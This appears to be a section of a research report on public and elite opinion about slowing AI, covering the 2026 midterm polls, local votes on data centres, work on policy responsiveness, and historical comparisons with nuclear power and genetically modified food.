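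Correlations can be roughly converted into the percentages in Converse's surveys. On a question with two evenly matched sides, a correlation of *r* means that a share (1 + *r*)/2 of people stay on the same side. The 0.64 correlation for opinion on AI's impact therefore means that 82% stay on the same side, compared with Converse's typical 65% (a correlation of 0.30) and his estimate of about 90% for congressmen (0.80). By this measure, opinion on AI's impact is much firmer than opinion on the average policy question in the 1950s, though less firm than a legislator's.

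The comparison makes opinion on AI look somewhat more stable than it is. The calculation covers only 1,089 people, probably because it leaves out those who were unsure in either survey, whose views are likely to be the least stable. The question was also about AI's effects in general, and people can consistently think AI is bad for the country while changing their minds about what to do. With only two surveys, it is also impossible to separate real changes of mind from accidental ticks in a neighbouring box, which Converse could do because he had three surveys.

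Opinion on data centres was less stable, with a correlation of 0.55. Over the four months, opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61%, while support fell from 21% to 14%. Opposition rose by 12.5 points among people who answered both times, so a change in who took part can't explain the increase. Opposition rose by 15 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats. The shares who expected AI to harm the country and who wanted more regulation barely changed.

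The level of opposition depends on the question, even when the trend doesn't. In March 2026, when Annenberg was finishing its first survey, Quinnipiac University found 65% opposed to a local AI data centre, 16 points above Annenberg's figure. In May, Gallup found seven in ten adults opposed, with 48% of all adults strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Annenberg asked about "data centers" without mentioning AI, and about a quarter to a third of its respondents chose "neither".

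### What a majority is worth in an election

People vote for candidates, who take positions on dozens of issues, so an opinion on AI affects an election only if it changes somebody's vote. Suppose 64% of voters want slower AI and 2% of that group vote on that basis. Those voters are 1.3% of the electorate (0.64 × 0.02). Now suppose 8% want faster AI and half of that group vote on it, perhaps because their jobs or investments depend on it. Those voters are 4% of the electorate. A candidate who cares only about winning would side with the 8%.

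To match the smaller group, 6.25% of the larger group would have to vote on AI. The result depends just as much on the other invented number. If only a tenth of the people who want faster AI voted on it, they would make up 0.8% of the electorate and the larger group would win. Half is probably too high a share for a group that size. It is more believable for the much smaller group of people who work in the industry or have invested heavily in it, but they have few votes.

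The midterm elections of November 3, 2026 give some idea of how many people actually want AI slowed. Pollsters mostly asked about data centres, which were how AI had entered the campaign. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) collects several of their results. Two more are reported in *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) and *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

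| What voters said | Share | Poll | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres influenced my vote "a lot" or "some" (asked directly) | 57% | TrueDot.ai | Lundry |
| AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% | NBC exit poll | Lundry |
| Data centres influenced my vote "a lot" or "some" (asked only of people who first said they had any influence) | 33% | TrueDot.ai | Lundry |
| AI data centres were crucial | about 25% | AP Voter Poll | Lundry |
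| Data centres were the most important issue in my vote | 3% | TrueDot.ai | Lundry |
| AI data centres are the most important issue facing the country | 3% | NBC, October | Reason |
| AI was what drove my vote | 1% | Cygnal | Mills |

The 33% and 57% figures come from a single experiment, in which TrueDot.ai randomly split its sample of 1,952 registered voters. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said a lot or some. It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, then asked only those who said yes how much. Of everyone in that half, 33% said a lot or some. OpenAI paid for the poll and had an interest in a low number, but because the split was random, the 24-point gap must come from the wording.

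The same effect probably explains part of NBC's 56%. In its exit poll, 90% of voters also called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living and 74% the war in Iran. When people can call every issue important, a middling score puts an issue well down the list. Voters in PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) ranked the economy first, with about four in ten calling it the top issue, and the state of democracy second, with about three in ten. AI came last of 13 issues in the poll for Bores's group.

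If everyone who named data centres as their top issue wanted slower AI, the 3% in two of the polls would be 4.7% of the 64%, and Cygnal's 1% would be 1.6%. Both are below the 6.25% in the example, though not by a lot. Reason argues that 3% is a lot for an issue nobody would have named in 2024, and that anger about data centres also feeds anger about prices, which voters ranked first. That seems right about data centres, but the implications for AI are less clear, because the more voters see data centres as a cause of high electricity bills, the less their votes are about AI. In TrueDot.ai's poll, 23% gave higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centres and 15% gave harms from AI.

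The 2026 results for candidates don't settle whether opposing data centres wins elections. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. But Republicans were unpopular on almost everything that year. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed data centres backed Democrats, though many would surely have done so anyway. Most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their own area, but they still mostly voted Republican.

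### When voters decide the question directly

A ballot measure removes the problem of salience, because voters answer one question and don't have to weigh it against the price of groceries. Few people called data centres their main concern, but the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of the 47 local measures that Lundry counted in ten states, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. (Mills gives 40 of 41, from a narrower count.) These were places where somebody had already proposed a data centre or feared one, so the margins overstate national support for restrictions, but the contrast with the candidate elections is still striking.

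The form of the measure made a large difference to support. Support averaged 78% for four outright bans, 74% for seven pauses, all in Maine, and 71% for 14 bans on data centres above a certain size. It averaged 51% for five measures that changed a procedure without mentioning data centres, such as by requiring a public vote on big developments. One of these five, in Harwood, North Dakota, was the only measure voters rejected. It would have required an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects went ahead.

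Five measures are a small sample, and voters may not have realised that the procedural ones had anything to do with data centres. Still, the pattern is bad news for milder ways of slowing AI, such as licences, audits and safety tests, which are also procedural. They are easier than a ban to defend to economists and officials, but may be harder to get voters excited about.

### What policymakers think voters want

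Policymakers respond to what they believe the public thinks. The political scientists David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed 3,765 American politicians, mostly in 2014, and found that both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, Republicans more so than Democrats. They suspected that politicians were generalising from the people who contact them, who were disproportionately Republican.

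Unelected elites, by contrast, tend to overestimate how much the public agrees with them. In *Elites misperceive the public*, an interview with Grossmann (2024), the political scientist Alexander Furnas describes a study he did with Timothy LaPira. They asked lobbyists, lawyers, federal officials, judges' clerks and political journalists whether they supported ten policies and what share of the public did, then compared the guesses with a survey of likely voters. People who strongly favoured a policy overestimated public support for it by about 12 points, and those who strongly opposed it underestimated support by about as much. Party, profession and strength of partisanship made almost no difference.

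If the same error applies to AI, an official who strongly opposes a slowdown would guess that 52% of Americans think AI is moving too fast, and one who strongly favours a slowdown would guess 76%. Both would still see a majority. The error matters more for Republican voters, because an official who strongly opposes a slowdown would guess 42% when the real figure is 54%, and would wrongly conclude that the party's voters shared that opposition. The people who draft bills and brief ministers are also mostly graduates in professional jobs, the group Lundgren and Tallberg found least insistent on safety.

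Showing officials the polls might not help much. Adam Thal, whom Grossmann also interviewed, found that politicians overestimated how many of their constituents were struggling financially, and that correcting them didn't really change their opinions. An official might also believe the 64% figure but ignore it, having correctly noticed that few people vote on AI. A poll about the speed of AI would give that official no reason to reconsider.

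Elected politicians can respond to the public when it is angry enough. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser whom Mills quotes, noted that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. He took this as a response to public opposition, though he hadn't seen the governors' private polling.

### Quiet politics

Low salience also changes who has influence between elections. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on hostile company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Voters paid little attention to the subject, and the organised managers of large companies usually got the rules they wanted. Culpepper argues that when voters aren't watching, politicians have little to lose by deferring to the people who know the subject best, and journalists rely on the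 same people. Once an issue becomes prominent, politicians have to consider how voters will see a decision, and expertise and lobbying count for less.

AI regulation fits the quiet case well. Someone has to decide which models a rule covers, what a safety test must measure and what counts as passing, and the companies have much of the knowledge needed for those decisions. According to Mills, Nick Penniman, the founder of the political reform group Issue One, described the industry's message to politicians as an invitation to regulate that nobody should take too seriously. Penniman has an interest in saying so, but Culpepper would expect companies to support regulation publicly while quietly weakening the details.

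The local politics of data centres can change quickly. In February 2026 the city council of Wilmington, a small town in Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of farmland and other rural land for data centres, a kind of decision few residents normally follow. Opponents collected enough signatures to force a vote, and in November about 80% of voters overturned all four rezonings, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed by then. They could do this because Ohio lets residents put such decisions on the ballot. There is no equivalent for a federal rule on training AI models, so public attention would have to last through the drafting of a law and the years of rule-making after it. Opinion on data centres moved by 12 points in four months, and it could presumably move back.

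### Whose preferences policy follows

The best-known research on policy responsiveness, or how closely government decisions follow public preferences, suggests that most voters have little influence on policy, even on issues they care about. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in US policy and recorded whether the government made each change within four years. They compared these outcomes with the views of people with middle incomes and people at the 90th income percentile, and with the positions of major interest groups.

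When Gilens and Page put the preferences of affluent people, middle-income people and interest groups into one regression, the preferences of the affluent and the interest groups each had a substantial independent relationship with policy, while those of middle-income people had almost none. Policy changes happened about 18% of the time when a fifth of the affluent supported them and about 45% of the time when four-fifths did.

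Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, criticizes the method behind this line of research. Gilens's earlier work concentrated on questions where rich and poor disagreed by more than ten points, which seems the natural way to find out who wins. Enns argues that this choice produces Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two groups disappears in the combined data.

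Some invented numbers show how. Take four policies on which rich and poor disagree.

| Who likes the policy more | Support among the poor | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| The rich | 20% | 30% |
| The rich | 40% | 40% |
| The poor | 60% | 25% |
| The poor | 80% | 35% |

Among the policies that the rich like more than the poor do, a policy with 20 points more support from the poor is 10 points more likely to be adopted. The same is true among the policies that the poor like more. But a straight line through all four policies is flat, so a researcher who saw only that line would conclude that the government ignores the poor.

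Something like this happened in the real data. Gilens had estimated the relationship between support and adoption, where 0 means that support makes no difference, at 0.02 for people at the 10th income percentile and 0.46 for the affluent. When Enns made the distributions of support comparable in his supplement, he got 0.44 for people at the 10th percentile and 0.31 for the affluent. Because the procedure drops some questions at random, he repeated it 1,000 times and reported the median.

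The critique undermines the claim that policy is unrelated to what poorer people want, but it doesn't prove that rich and poor have equal influence. In the invented table, policies that the poor like more have a lower chance of adoption than their support would suggest, which a defender of Gilens could attribute to the influence of the rich. The critique also casts doubt on how rich the "affluent" are. In 2022 a household at the 90th percentile had an income of $155,400, which Enns points out is about what two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together.

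In Gilens's data, the views of these households and of people on middle incomes had a correlation of 0.94, so any attempt to separate their influence is fragile, including a regression that uses every question. In an ordinary regression, the uncertainty of each group's estimate is about three times what it would be if their views were unrelated (1/√(1 − 0.94²) ≈ 2.9).

Gilens and Page's claim that policy follows the preferences of affluent people more than those of average citizens may matter less for AI than for taxes. Majorities of both rich and poor people seem to want more AI regulation, though they differ in how strongly they want it. When both groups want the same thing, researchers can't tell whose preferences the government followed, and the result is the same either way. The claim therefore gives little reason to expect that a slowdown would fail because only the poor wanted it.

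Two other results from Gilens and Page are more relevant. They found that interest groups had influence of their own, and Enns's critique doesn't test that finding directly because it is about comparisons between groups of citizens. They also found a strong bias towards the status quo. Even when 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43% of the time, and support for slower AI is well short of 80%. The bias helps people who want faster AI, because a slowdown needs a new law or rule, while fast development needs only inaction.

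The very rich disagree with the public more than the merely affluent do, and surveys like Gilens's include too few of them to measure how often they get the policies they want. Enns compared the public's answers on 66 policy questions with those of a sample of wealthy people in the Chicago area, whose median wealth was $7.5 million, and found a correlation of 0.67. The founders of AI companies and their main investors belong to this group, but they don't all want the same AI policy. Fortune reports that leaders of frontier AI companies have themselves called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

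## Nuclear power: most experts in favour, much of the public against

In the 1970s and 1980s, much of the public turned against nuclear power while most energy experts stayed in favour. Some countries then stopped building reactors and others carried on, so the history of nuclear power shows how a gap between expert and public opinion can affect a technology.

De Kirby and Nordhaus reviewed 50 years of research on attitudes to nuclear power to help its advocates win people over. Their review, *Nuclear Cognition*, reports that 70% to 80% of Americans supported nuclear power in surveys before the late 1970s. Support then fell steeply, and some surveys in the mid-to-late 1980s put it below 40%. Over the same period, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, and one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded in 1986 and spread radioactive material over much of Europe.

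### What decision makers thought in 1980

In October 1980, between the two accidents, researchers posted a questionnaire to 472 of the most influential people in American nuclear policy, and 58% replied. Cohen and Lichter, in *Nuclear Power* (1983), compared the answers of seven groups: the nuclear industry, its financiers, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (which licenses reactors), other regulators, Congress, outside experts, and the leaders of anti-nuclear and environmental organisations.

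Among the outside experts, 95% supported nuclear power and 69% wanted to develop it rapidly. In a separate survey of 279 energy scientists, the figures were 95% and 70%. About four in five respondents in Congress and at other regulators were also in favour. All 12 activist leaders wanted to halt development, and eight also wanted to dismantle existing plants.

Cohen and Lichter chose people for their importance, not at random, and only 27% of those they approached in Congress replied. Some of the "outside" experts were consultants at firms that served the nuclear industry. The survey of energy scientists makes it less likely that the 95% came from a biased choice of people, though many energy scientists also had careers tied to the field.

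Although 95% of energy scientists supported developing nuclear power, one in five called its risks unacceptable, so at least 15% must have held both views. Those who did may have expected engineers to reduce the risks, or thought the alternatives were worse.

The activists also disagreed with everyone else about which considerations should decide the matter. Of the activist leaders, 83% called moral considerations very important to nuclear development, and half said the same of engineering. Among industry respondents, the figures were 20% and 87%. Better safety data could settle only part of such a dispute. A columnist for Common Dreams (2016), a left-wing news site, made a similar point about a later Pew poll in which 65% of scientists favoured building more plants, calling this a political preference, unlike the scientific consensus that the planet is warming.

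Public opinion and regulation had both moved towards the activists despite their isolation, and Cohen and Lichter concluded that the activists had acquired "a kind of veto power" over nuclear development. The survey is better evidence of the isolation than of the veto, because it measured what people thought and did not examine who caused utilities to cancel reactors. The utilities also had financial reasons to cancel.

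### Ideology, journalists and distrust

Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, proposed an explanation for the gap between scientists and the public. They argued that some elite groups worried about nuclear risk partly as a substitute for criticising American society more directly. In their account, journalists who shared this outlook let it influence their coverage and gave a few anti-nuclear scientists a great deal of attention. The public came to believe that scientists were far more divided than they were, and support for nuclear power fell.

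The following year, the political scientist Charles Helm doubted that opposition to nuclear power was a stand-in for criticism of capitalism. The journal printed his objection with a reply as *Is Opposition to Nuclear Energy an Ideological Critique?* (1988). The last step, from misjudging scientists' views to opposing nuclear power, also has a problem. When Bullock and Courtel told Americans how many scientists supported nuclear power, they corrected their estimates but didn't become more favourable to it.

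Plutzer and colleagues (1998), in *Ideology and Elites Perceptions of the Safety of New Technologies*, tested Rothman and Lichter's theory through telephone interviews with random samples of scientists, journalists and federal policymakers. They took the theory to predict that journalists, being especially liberal, would be the most sceptical of claims that a technology is safe, and that scientists' judgements would be free of ideology. Political ideology was in fact related to judgements of safety in all three groups. Profession still made a small difference after they controlled for ideology and other traits.

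The result supports half of the theory. Ideology did affect how influential people judged risk, but it affected scientists too, so their confidence in nuclear power wasn't a neutral standard from which journalists had departed. The link between ideology and judgement also doesn't show who was wrong. A conservative engineer who thinks reactors are safe may be as influenced by politics as a liberal reporter who thinks they are dangerous.

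Distrust is a competing explanation that does not depend on press coverage. Slovic, Flynn and Layman (1991), in *Perceived risk, trust, and the politics of nuclear waste*, traced the public's fear to images of dread that date from the discovery of radioactivity and that nuclear weapons later made real. They added that the military's mishandling of its own radioactive waste had created deep distrust. On this account, people had good reasons to doubt official assurances.

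*Psychological Factors in the Nuclear Power Controversy* (Levi and Holder, 1988), a survey of 289 students at a university near a nuclear plant, fits the distrust explanation. Supporters and opponents had equal factual knowledge of nuclear power, but supporters put more trust in what government and industry officials said and in their willingness to protect the public. Students at one university don't represent a whole country, and people may trust the officials because they already support nuclear power. Still, the result counts against the idea that opponents simply needed better information.

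### Who opposed nuclear power in Europe

The longest record of European opinion comes from the Eurobarometer, a regular survey of the member states of what is now the European Union. *The divergent social attitudes toward nuclear energy across Europe* (Franchino 2014) combined 11 of these surveys from 1978 to 2008, with more than 100,000 respondents. The share who considered nuclear energy unacceptably risky rose after both accidents and fell gradually in the 20 years after Chernobyl, but returned to its earlier level in only some countries.

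People on the left were more likely than people on the right to reject nuclear power. In Britain, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, people who lived closer to a plant were more supportive. In Germany, Belgium and Italy, among others, people on the left were more hostile the closer they lived, while people on the right were more favourable. In nearly all the countries that had nuclear power, accidents changed the views of people in the political centre the most, probably because those views were the least settled.

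In France, the exception, left-wing opponents of nuclear power changed their minds more readily than anyone else, and those living near a plant were less hostile. Each survey questioned different people, so Franchino could compare types of respondent over time but not follow individuals.

The role of education and social class in attitudes to nuclear power is relevant to the question of who worries about AI. A theory associated with the political scientist Ronald Inglehart holds that people who grow up in prosperity develop "postmaterialist" values, caring less about economic growth and more about the environment and self-expression. On this theory, a new, highly educated middle class led the opposition to nuclear power. Yet multilevel studies, which separate the influence of a person's own traits from that of their country, have found that people of higher social status are more likely to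 support nuclear power.

Graduates can be more favourable to nuclear power than other people and still make up most of the activists against it, because activists are a tiny and unusual part of the opposition. For example, if 200 of 1,000 adults are graduates, and 40% of the graduates and 50% of the others oppose nuclear power, there are 80 graduate opponents and 400 other opponents. If one in ten of the graduate opponents and one in a hundred of the others become activists, eight of the 12 activists are graduates.

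Activists also held different beliefs from ordinary opponents. For *Ideological Themes in the Antinuclear Movement* (1983), Ladd, Hood and Van Liere surveyed 420 people at a national anti-nuclear rally. The demonstrators gave various reasons for opposing nuclear power but agreed that the plants should be shut and replaced with alternative energy and conservation. Most Americans who told pollsters they disliked nuclear power didn't go nearly so far. De Kirby and Nordhaus report that only a modest share have wanted to close every plant, and that in a 2012 survey respondents chose "unsure" more than twice as often as any other answer.

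In the United States, leaders seem to have split over nuclear power before voters did. According to Dissent's *Ideology and the Politics of Energy*, outright opposition was largely confined to a left-wing fringe until Three Mile Island. De Kirby and Nordhaus describe elites dividing from the 1960s onwards between those who value equality and those more comfortable with hierarchy and markets, and the public later dividing along the same lines. The division was widest among the educated and politically engaged, as Zaller's model predicts when leaders disagree.

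### Why similar opposition had different results

By the late 1970s nuclear power had provoked protests in nearly every country of Western Europe, and governments had responded in very different ways. *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (Kitschelt 1986) attributes the differences to the openings each political system gave protesters. It compares four democracies by how easily new groups could get their demands into politics and how well the government could carry out its decisions.

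| Country | Getting new demands into politics | Government's power to carry out policy | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Hard | Strong | Large protests, and a programme that went ahead almost unchanged |
| Sweden | Easy | Strong | An election issue in 1976 and a referendum in 1980 |
| United States | Easy | Weak | Hearings, lawsuits, delays and cancelled reactors |
| West Germany | Hard | Weak | Occupied building sites, lawsuits and long delays |

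The contrast between France and West Germany is the most instructive, because both had strong protest movements and depended on imported energy. Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, an undated draft, explains how the courts made a difference. In West Germany, a lawsuit against a building permit automatically stopped work unless officials declared that the public interest required construction to continue. In March 1975 a Freiburg court set aside the declaration for a plant at Wyhl because it doubted that a delay would cause an electricity shortage. In 1976 parliament required every safety precaution that science and technology allowed, a standard so vague that judges had to decide what it meant. In 1977 courts suspended work at four more sites.

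The German courts had not always been so receptive. They rejected the few early lawsuits, when all the parties supported nuclear power, and their rulings became inconsistent once politicians began to disagree. In a case over a plant at Brokdorf, the judges asked how they could identify the public interest when politicians hadn't settled it. Between 1975 and 1981, French opponents sued over more than 14 planned plants and lost almost every time. France had no atomic energy law that set out safety principles, so opponents could usually argue only that officials had broken procedure.

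Even the German court victories mostly delayed reactors. Kitschelt noted in 1986 that no appeals court in West Germany or the United States had ever permanently revoked a reactor's licence. But nuclear power became more expensive, because officials spent longer on each permit to protect it from lawsuits, and stricter safety rules required more steel, concrete and engineering. Kolb cites an estimate that German nuclear electricity cost 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour and would have cost 6.1 without the court orders and changes in safety rules.

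Referendums gave opponents a more direct way to stop a reactor, but the results were often very close. Kolb reports that Austrians voted in 1978 by 50.47% to 49.53% against opening a finished plant at Zwentendorf. The governing Social Democrats had called the vote expecting to win, and leading conservatives urged people to vote no, although their party took no official side. Two years later, Swedes chose to build six more reactors. Dorothy Nelkin, a researcher at Cornell University, reported in the magazine Resources that this option won 39.4%, about a point ahead of its nearest rival. A Swiss proposal to let local authorities veto plants failed by a similar margin.

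Austria therefore ended up with an unused power station and Sweden with six more reactors, although opinion was divided almost identically in the two countries. Italy voted in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and gave up nuclear power as a result. In 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, Italians rejected a plan to restart it. Both Italian votes took place while a disaster was fresh in people's minds, and campaigners cannot control that timing.

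Critical public opinion doesn't seem to have set the successful countries apart. Koopmans and Duyvendak, in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (1995), compared opinion in eight countries with the share of each country's 1974 nuclear plans that it had carried out by 1988. The lead in the table is the percentage of people who found the risks unacceptable minus the percentage who found nuclear energy worthwhile, so a negative figure means supporters outnumbered opponents.

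| Country | Opponents' lead, 1978 | Opponents' lead, 1987 | Share of 1974 plan carried out by 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 12 | 6 | 132% |
| France | 2 | −3 | 103% |
| Switzerland | −2 | 10 | 84% |
| West Germany | 11 | 19 | 72% |
| United Kingdom | −32 | 1 | 44% |
| Netherlands | 26 | 27 | 11% |
| Italy | −24 | 46 | 0% |
| Denmark | −3 | 49 | 0% |

(The Swiss figures come from referendums in 1979 and 1990.) The opponents' lead in 1978 correlates at 0.28 with the share of the plan carried out, so countries with more opposition at the start built slightly more of their plans, if anything. The lead in 1987 correlates at −0.81, so countries with more opposition by then had built less. Koopmans and Duyvendak concluded that anti-nuclear opinion mostly followed success against nuclear power and did not cause it. People took a stalled programme as a sign that something was wrong with the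 technology, but got used to nuclear power where the programme went ahead regardless.

Polls in France fit this interpretation. Nelkin reports that after Three Mile Island, more than 75% of French respondents thought that a similar accident could happen there and that the authorities wouldn't tell the truth about it. Yet 45% wanted to continue the nuclear programme and 37% did not.

Koopmans and Duyvendak's conclusion is less secure for Italy, where opinion swung sharply after Chernobyl and before the vote. In Britain, the industry's own problems, rather than protest, caused most of the cuts. Eight countries are also too few to rule out a third cause, such as disagreements among politicians that both stalled a programme and alarmed the public.

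Kolb's larger comparison suggests that politicians were that cause. Kolb counted how many of the reactors planned in 18 rich countries before Chernobyl were never built or were later shut down. Conflict among politicians, between and within parties, had the strongest relationship with these cuts, followed by hostile public opinion. The strength of the protest movement had no statistically significant relationship with them.

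Anti-nuclear movements did best in Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, where no reactor was running when they began. Among the other 14 countries, movements achieved more where the political system had more veto points. Kolb's explanation is that governments rarely changed their minds once they had spent heavily on nuclear power, so opponents could only obstruct construction.

Kolb's measure is weakened because it includes reactors that companies dropped for financial reasons. Politicians also tended to quarrel most where the public was most hostile, and 18 cases are too few to separate the two influences cleanly. Rucht (1990) compared the United States, France and West Germany in *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles* and argued, more broadly, that the idea of political opportunity was too simple to explain how varied the movements and their tactics were. Most of these researchers would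 still accept the conclusion of *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a comparative study of Western Europe and beyond, that neither critical public opinion nor large protests were enough to change policy. The French government, for example, changed almost nothing despite very large protests, including one of 40,000 to 60,000 people at Malville in 1977.

### Costs, interest rates and demand

Some researchers think nuclear power stalled for economic reasons and that protesters took the credit. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand for electricity grew more slowly than planners had forecast, which left many reactors without customers. De Kirby and Nordhaus blame American costs on unstable regulation, cheap natural gas and the habit of building each reactor to a new design. Utilities had good reasons to cancel plants even where nobody was protesting.

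High interest rates made construction delays more expensive. A company that borrows $100 million at the end of each year for six years, at 12% interest, owes about $812 million when its reactor opens. If the same $600 million of borrowing is spread evenly over 12 years, it owes about $1.21 billion. At 4% interest, the delay raises the debt only from $663 million to $751 million. American interest rates were very high around 1980, so a lawsuit or new safety rule that delayed construction cost a company far more then than it would have when rates were low.

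This makes it hard to separate the effects of protest from those of economics. Kolb accepts that American utilities abandoned reactors mainly for economic reasons, but argues that protest had helped make them uneconomic. Protesters would also have achieved much less against a cheap technology that everyone needed.

Weak demand explains the general retreat quite well. Nelkin reports that in 1973 the European Economic Community expected 160,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 1985, and by 1979 it expected only 71,000. But slow growth affected all of these countries, so it can't explain why they ended up so different. Kitschelt also considered a theory that governments shield nuclear power from protest where the national energy industry is weak. The theory fits France and the United States but not West Germany and Sweden, whose governments retreated even though their energy industries were also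 fairly weak.

### The recent return of support

Support for nuclear power rose quickly in Europe after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Brugidou and Bouillet (2023), in *A return to grace for nuclear power in European public opinion*, compared polls from 2021 and 2022 and found increases of 18 points in Italy, 15 in Germany, 14 in Britain, 13 in Spain and 12 in Belgium. Support also rose among people with no party loyalty, who had leaned against nuclear power before the war. Brugidou works for EDF, the company that runs France's reactors.

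People don't seem to have decided that nuclear power was safe. In France, Germany and Britain, 60% to 70% still thought that an underground nuclear waste site would be dangerous for people living nearby. Average support rose by 28% for nuclear power and 39% for coal-fired power, relative to earlier levels. Energy had become expensive and scarce, and people became keener on most ways of producing it. De Kirby and Nordhaus similarly found that perceived benefits predict support for nuclear power better than perceived risks do, and that American support has followed worries about energy shortages over the decades.

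The war can't explain all of the shift in opinion. In France, an election campaign in 2021 had already turned some voters against wind power, and Brugidou and Bouillet think this contributed to the later shift. In some countries, policy changed less than opinion. Belgium postponed closing its reactors by ten years, but Germany kept its last three running only until April 2023, despite a 15-point rise in support.

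### Which parts carry over to AI

AI experts are much more divided than nuclear experts were. In 1980, 95 percent of energy scientists supported nuclear power. By contrast, most of the AI experts Pew surveyed feared too little regulation, and some of the most famous AI researchers signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Campaigners for slower AI therefore have expert support that anti-nuclear campaigners mostly lacked.

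That advantage may be smaller than it looks. Kolb cites research on European protest which found that scientists disagreed strongly in every country, and that only disagreement among politicians varied with the protests' results. A vocal minority of scientists was apparently enough to supply opponents with arguments. If AI follows the same pattern, expert warnings will affect policy mainly where a party or a faction within one adopts them, and a government united behind fast development could ignore them as France did.

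The comparison between nuclear power and AI is least reliable on accidents. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl each had a date, a place and an obvious cause. Harm from AI may be spread over many people, as with lost jobs, or people may dispute whether AI caused it. A large AI-enabled cyberattack or infrastructure failure would be more like the nuclear accidents.

Chernobyl spread radioactive fallout over most of Europe but didn't produce protest everywhere. Koopmans and Duyvendak found a surge in Germany, a smaller rise in Switzerland, and very little in France or the Netherlands. German campaigners were already fighting a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf, where 80,000 people had demonstrated less than a month before the accident. German officials also contradicted one another in public, with state and local authorities closing playgrounds and banning fresh vegetables while the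 federal government called the risk slight. The Dutch government, with an election coming, postponed its decision on new reactors, which left protesters without a target. An AI accident would probably matter most in a country where campaigners already had a particular bill or project to fight over.

A reactor's neighbours can sue, vote or occupy the site. An AI model has no neighbours, but data centres do, which partly explains why the American ballot measures of 2026 dealt with them. However, a town that refuses a data centre may only send it elsewhere, and its residents can still use the AI that runs there, whereas a country that refuses a reactor avoids having one.

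Delay also affects the two industries' finances differently. A utility earns nothing from a half-built reactor, so each month of delay adds to its debts. An AI company can keep selling its current model while a regulator examines the next one. Delay would hurt it mainly by letting rivals catch up, so a rule that bound all the leading companies equally would cost each much less than a rule that bound it alone.

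Kolb's finding about countries without reactors is discouraging for anyone who wants to halt AI as a whole. People already use AI at work and at home, and companies have spent heavily on it, so it resembles nuclear power in the countries where opponents could obstruct it but rarely end it. More advanced AI that no company has yet built is closer to nuclear power in Denmark and Norway, since fewer people have a stake in it.

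Koopmans and Duyvendak's results also suggest that politicians needn't wait for a settled majority before slowing AI. If opinion on nuclear power followed what governments did, then a slowdown imposed with modest support might become more popular once it was in force, and a failed attempt might persuade people that fast AI development was inevitable. That would depend on whether the slowdown had visible costs. Europeans warmed to nuclear power again when energy bills rose, and voters could turn against an AI slowdown just as quickly if they came to blame it for a weak economy.

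## Genetically modified food: a halt in Europe, approval in the United States

Farmers have long improved crops by crossing plants and keeping the best offspring. Genetic engineers insert chosen genes directly into a plant, sometimes from another species such as a bacterium. Most of the first genetically modified (GM) crops grown on a large scale, in the mid-1990s, either survived a weedkiller or produced their own insecticide. Seed companies such as Monsanto promised higher yields and less spraying. Opponents feared that GM crops would harm health, spread modified genes to wild plants, and give a few companies control over farming.

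Most scientists thought GM food was safe, but much of the public on both sides of the Atlantic doubted it. American farmers widely adopted GM crops within a few years, while the European Union approved no new ones between late 1998 and 2004. As with nuclear power, places with similar gaps between expert and public opinion had very different outcomes.

### The 51-point gap

The best-known measure of the gap comes from Pew Research Center, which asked the American public and scientists in 2014 whether GM food was safe to eat. Of the 2,002 adults in the public sample (Agri-Pulse, 2015), 37% thought it generally safe and 57% thought it unsafe (Pew Research Center, *Chapter 6*, 2015). Of the 3,748 scientists, all US members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, 88% said safe and 11% said unsafe (beSpacific, *How Different Groups Think about Scientific Issues*, quoting Pew's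 report). The 51-point difference was the largest in the comparison, ahead of those on human evolution and climate change (Starobinets, *Survey identifies variety of opinion gaps between scientists and public*, 2015).

Education and knowledge of science account for a good part of the gap between scientists and the public. Among members of the public with a postgraduate degree, 57% thought GM food safe. Pew Research Center estimated that an adult with a postgraduate degree and more knowledge of science had a 65% chance of saying "safe", compared with 30% for someone with a high school education or less and little knowledge of science. Even the best-informed members of the public were therefore 23 points below the scientists. People with science degrees were no more likely to say "safe" than people with other degrees.

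The campaign group GMO Free USA objected that Pew never tested what the scientists knew about GM food (reprinted in GMWatch's *GMO Free USA questions the findings of a survey*, 2015). The objection is fair, because the association's members work in every field, and a physicist's opinion of GM maize may rest on trust in biologists. But the specialists reached a similar conclusion. Collins, in *Do Scientists Understand Genetically Modified Foods?*, cites a review by the US National Academies that found no persuasive evidence that GM crops had harmed health or the environment.

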